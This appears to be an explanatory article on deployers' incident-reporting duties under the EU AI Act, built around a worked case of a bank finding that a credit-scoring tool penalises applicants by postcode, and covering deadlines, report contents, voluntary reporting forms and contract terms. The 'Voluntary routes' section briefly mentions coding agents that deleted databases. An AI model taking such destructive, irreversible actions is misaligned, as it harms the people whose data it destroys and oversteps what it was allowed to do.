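Deployers don't have to do any of this yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

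The postponement names the part of the Act that contains Article 26 but does not mention Articles 72 and 73. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives a start date of 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, dates incident reporting from December 2027, like the other duties. The central bank's reading makes more sense because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk also don't apply until December 2027.

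Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the rules apply to a system first sold before the start date only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies sold later, so a bank could buy an unchanged 2027 credit-scoring tool in 2029 and neither the bank nor the builder would have these duties. Vendors and buyers will probably argue over whether retraining a model changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

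### A bank finds a biased credit score

Suppose it is 2029, the rules apply, and a bank uses a tool it bought to score loan applications. The tool handles 20,000 applications in a year, including 2,000 from districts where most residents belong to one ethnic minority. It rejects 45% of the applicants from these districts and 25% of the others.

That gap doesn't prove a fault, because incomes may differ. The bank can't find out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, but it can look at borrowers whose scores were just high enough to get a loan. Of 300 such borrowers from the districts, 6 defaulted (2%), compared with 100 of 2,000 from elsewhere (5%). A difference this large would arise by chance only about one time in 50. People from the districts are therefore safer borrowers than others with the same score, so the tool is underrating them.

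The bank then reruns the 900 rejected applications from the districts, changing only the postcode. The tool now accepts 270 of them. So the postcode alone decided the outcome for these applicants, and the repayment figures suggest it shouldn't have.

What the bank has to do depends on when it learns this:

| What the bank knows | OECD term | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The fault appeared in a silent trial, before the tool had influenced any loans | Hazard | Not a serious incident, but the duty to suspend and warn probably applies |
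| The tool has wrongly cost one person a loan | Incident | Probably not a serious incident, because of the scale, but the bank must suspend and warn |
| The tool has wrongly cost about 270 people a loan | Incident | Probably a serious incident |

The European Commission's draft sets no number for "large scale", but it gives an example very close to this case, a model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. Banks already report major computer failures under a separate EU law, so the draft would limit their AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights, which would still cover this fault.

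Under the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours for deployers. The bank would have a day to tell the builder, and would then tell the regulator, normally its financial supervisor. The builder would have up to 15 days to make its own report. If the tool had done the same at banks in several countries, that limit could fall to two days. The bank can't know whether the shorter limit applies, because only the builder knows who its other customers are.

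The start of the 24 hours is less clear. Article 26 refers to a deployer that has "identified" a serious incident, and the bank's analysis might take weeks. The safest course is to suspend the tool and warn the builder and the regulator as soon as the repayment figures look wrong, since the duty to do so requires only a reason to suspect a risk.

### If the builder doesn't answer

A deployer that can't reach the builder takes over the builder's duties under Article 73, with any necessary adjustments. Under the draft, the deployer can treat the builder as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. This keeps a bankrupt or evasive builder from blocking a report. The bank can report on time, switch the tool off and have loan officers reconsider the 270 refusals, but it can't do the builder's work of finding out why the model gives the postcode so much weight and repairing the model.

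To finish the investigation, the bank needs several things from the builder:

- the dates of updates, and which version scored each application
- whether the postcode, or another input that stands in for it, affects the score, and by how much
- access to the old version, so that it can rescore applications after an update
- whether the same gap appears at other banks
- test results for any fix, broken down by group

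The bank also has to be careful about what it sends the builder. To show that the tool disadvantages an ethnic group and not just some districts, it may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU law protects strictly. Since July 2026, the Digital Omnibus has allowed deployers to use such data to detect bias when no alternative is adequate, but they can't give other parties access to it. The bank could send total counts and artificial test applications instead of its customers' records.

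### What to put in a report

A report is useless if the recipient can't tell which system it concerns. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about reporting flaws in AI. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (a website, an API or another company's product) and the user's location, which determines which laws apply. Of these details, most reporting forms have a specific field only for the model's name.

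For the bank's report, that would mean the tool's version, the cutoff the bank had set, and the dates. It should also include:

- the evidence: a few pairs of test applications that differ only in postcode, with both scores
- the frequency: 270 of 900, and how the bank chose those 900
- the ground truth: the repayment figures, and the fact that they cover only accepted borrowers
- the harm: how many people lost a loan, and whether the bank has contacted them
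- the response: when the bank suspended the tool, and which logs it has preserved

The test pairs are probably the most valuable part, because the builder and any other bank with the tool can run them in minutes. The frequency matters more to a regulator that has to judge the scale.

### Voluntary routes

Article 73 would not require anyone to report most of the faults in earlier cases, even once it applies. New York City's chatbot gave unlawful advice and coding agents deleted databases, but neither kind of system is obviously high-risk. A deployer can still report such a fault to the builder, a security organisation or a public database.

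An organisation that finds a fault in an AI system built by someone else may struggle to find the right place to report it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Developers' forms covered only their own products, so someone who found a flaw that affected several companies' models had to report it several times.

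FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues built in response, accepts reports of any flaw, whether or not it has caused harm. It has six required fields and up to 30 in total, depending on earlier answers. Users can send the completed report to several developers, coordinating bodies and databases at once, or download it. Reports are machine-readable, which should make it easier for recipients to match them with others about the same model.

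This form would suit a company that finds a flaw in a widely used language model, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google collaborated on the form's design. It would help the bank less, because a small credit-scoring company is unlikely to be on the list of recipients, even though the form accepts reports on any AI system. The bank would have to download the report and send it to the vendor itself. Submitting the form also does not force a recipient to fix the fault or warn other customers.

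Aggregated individual reporting, proposed in 2025, would let members of the public report problems with a particular AI system that affects them. Whoever runs the scheme would look for patterns across the reports. People could file a report without proving that the system was at fault.

Suppose ten banks use the same credit-scoring tool, which has a fault affecting applicants from certain districts. Each bank gets six complaints about refused loans, three of them from these districts. The districts account for a sixth of all refusals, so a bank would expect one of its six complaints to come from them. Three or more would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and few banks would investigate a result like that. Together, the banks have 60 complaints, 30 of them from the districts instead of the expected 10. Thirty or more would occur by chance less than once in 100 million times. Even if refused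 applicants from the districts were twice as likely to complain as others, the expected number would be only 17.

Pooling works here because the fault is in the shared tool. As with New York's pooled hiring audits, pooling could hide a fault that came from one bank's settings. Pooling also depends on knowing that all ten banks use the same tool. Article 26 will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but it doesn't explicitly require them to name the product.

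### Objections to the EU's rules

Incident reporting under the Act has a high threshold. The European Commission's draft defends it as a way to spare regulators a flood of reports that need no action. This is a fair argument about regulators' time, but a fault that has denied one person a loan this month may deny hundreds by next year, and it is easiest to fix now. The duty to suspend and warn partly solves this problem because it applies to faults of any scale. It may matter more than incident reporting, provided deployers act on it.

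The Act also relies heavily on the builder's instructions. If the builder instructs the bank to check only that the tool is running and its inputs are complete, a bank that does so has a good case that it monitored the tool properly, even if it never compared groups. The draft also excludes incidents that result from users' unexpected errors, so a vendor could blame the bank's choice of cutoff, much as Epic blamed the threshold in Michigan's sepsis audit. Regulators should be suspicious of instructions that omit the most obvious harms, and a bank should ask for better instructions before it buys the tool.

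One fault can lead to many reports. Ten banks might each notify the builder and a regulator, the builder would make its own reports, and some events would also fall under EU laws on data breaches or cybersecurity. The Commission has promised to explain how these rules interact. Duplicate reports have some value, since ten independent reports are much better evidence of a shared fault than one. They are a burden mainly when each recipient wants different information and nobody combines the results.

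Fear of liability is harder to deal with. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, for the most powerful general-purpose models, the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Similar wording for high-risk systems would help a little, but people who were refused loans could still try to use the reported facts in court. Not reporting is also risky, because breaches of Article 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

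A bank can avoid this dilemma by never comparing how its system treats different groups. Deployers have to warn and report only when they have reason to suspect a risk or have identified an incident, and a bank that makes no comparison may never do either. The Digital Omnibus permits deployers to test for bias but states that it doesn't oblige them to, whereas New York makes employers commission an audit every year. This seems the most serious of the objections, because the most careful deployers will have the most to report.

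### Terms to put in the contract

The Act gives deployers few direct rights against builders. It requires them to keep only the logs they control, for instance, so if the contract leaves the logs with the vendor, the bank has nothing to keep. The vendor must then keep them for at least six months, but that is too short for the bank's repayment test, since borrowers may take a year or more to default. A contract can fill such gaps:

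| Term | Why it would help |
|---|---|
| Notice of every change before it takes effect, with a version number | The bank can compare results from before and after |
| Logs that the bank can export, kept for as long as the loans run | It can check old scores against repayments |
| The right to test, including with altered applications and earlier versions | It can isolate the effect of one input, such as the postcode |
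| An answer within 24 hours of a fault report, and preservation of the evidence | It can meet its own deadline and investigate the cause |
| Prompt notice of faults that other customers find | It doesn't have to discover every fault itself |
| Permission to share findings with regulators, other customers and public databases | A confidentiality clause can't keep the fault secret |

The second-to-last term is the most direct way for one deployer's discovery to reach other deployers. The Act requires a builder to inform deployers, where applicable, when it corrects a system that breaks the rules. But the builder initially decides whether a system breaks the rules, and a fault can matter to customers without breaking any.

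If one company takes over from another as the provider of a high-risk AI system, for instance by substantially modifying it, the amended Article 25 of the EU AI Act generally requires the original builder to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. An ordinary deployer has no such right, but it can ask for the same things in its contract, and its lawyers can model some of the wording on Article 25.

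A large bank can probably get most of these terms, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. The small bank could negotiate jointly with other small banks or choose a vendor that already allows testing. At minimum, it can keep its own record of each application, score and repayment, which is enough to check whether people with the same score repay equally often.
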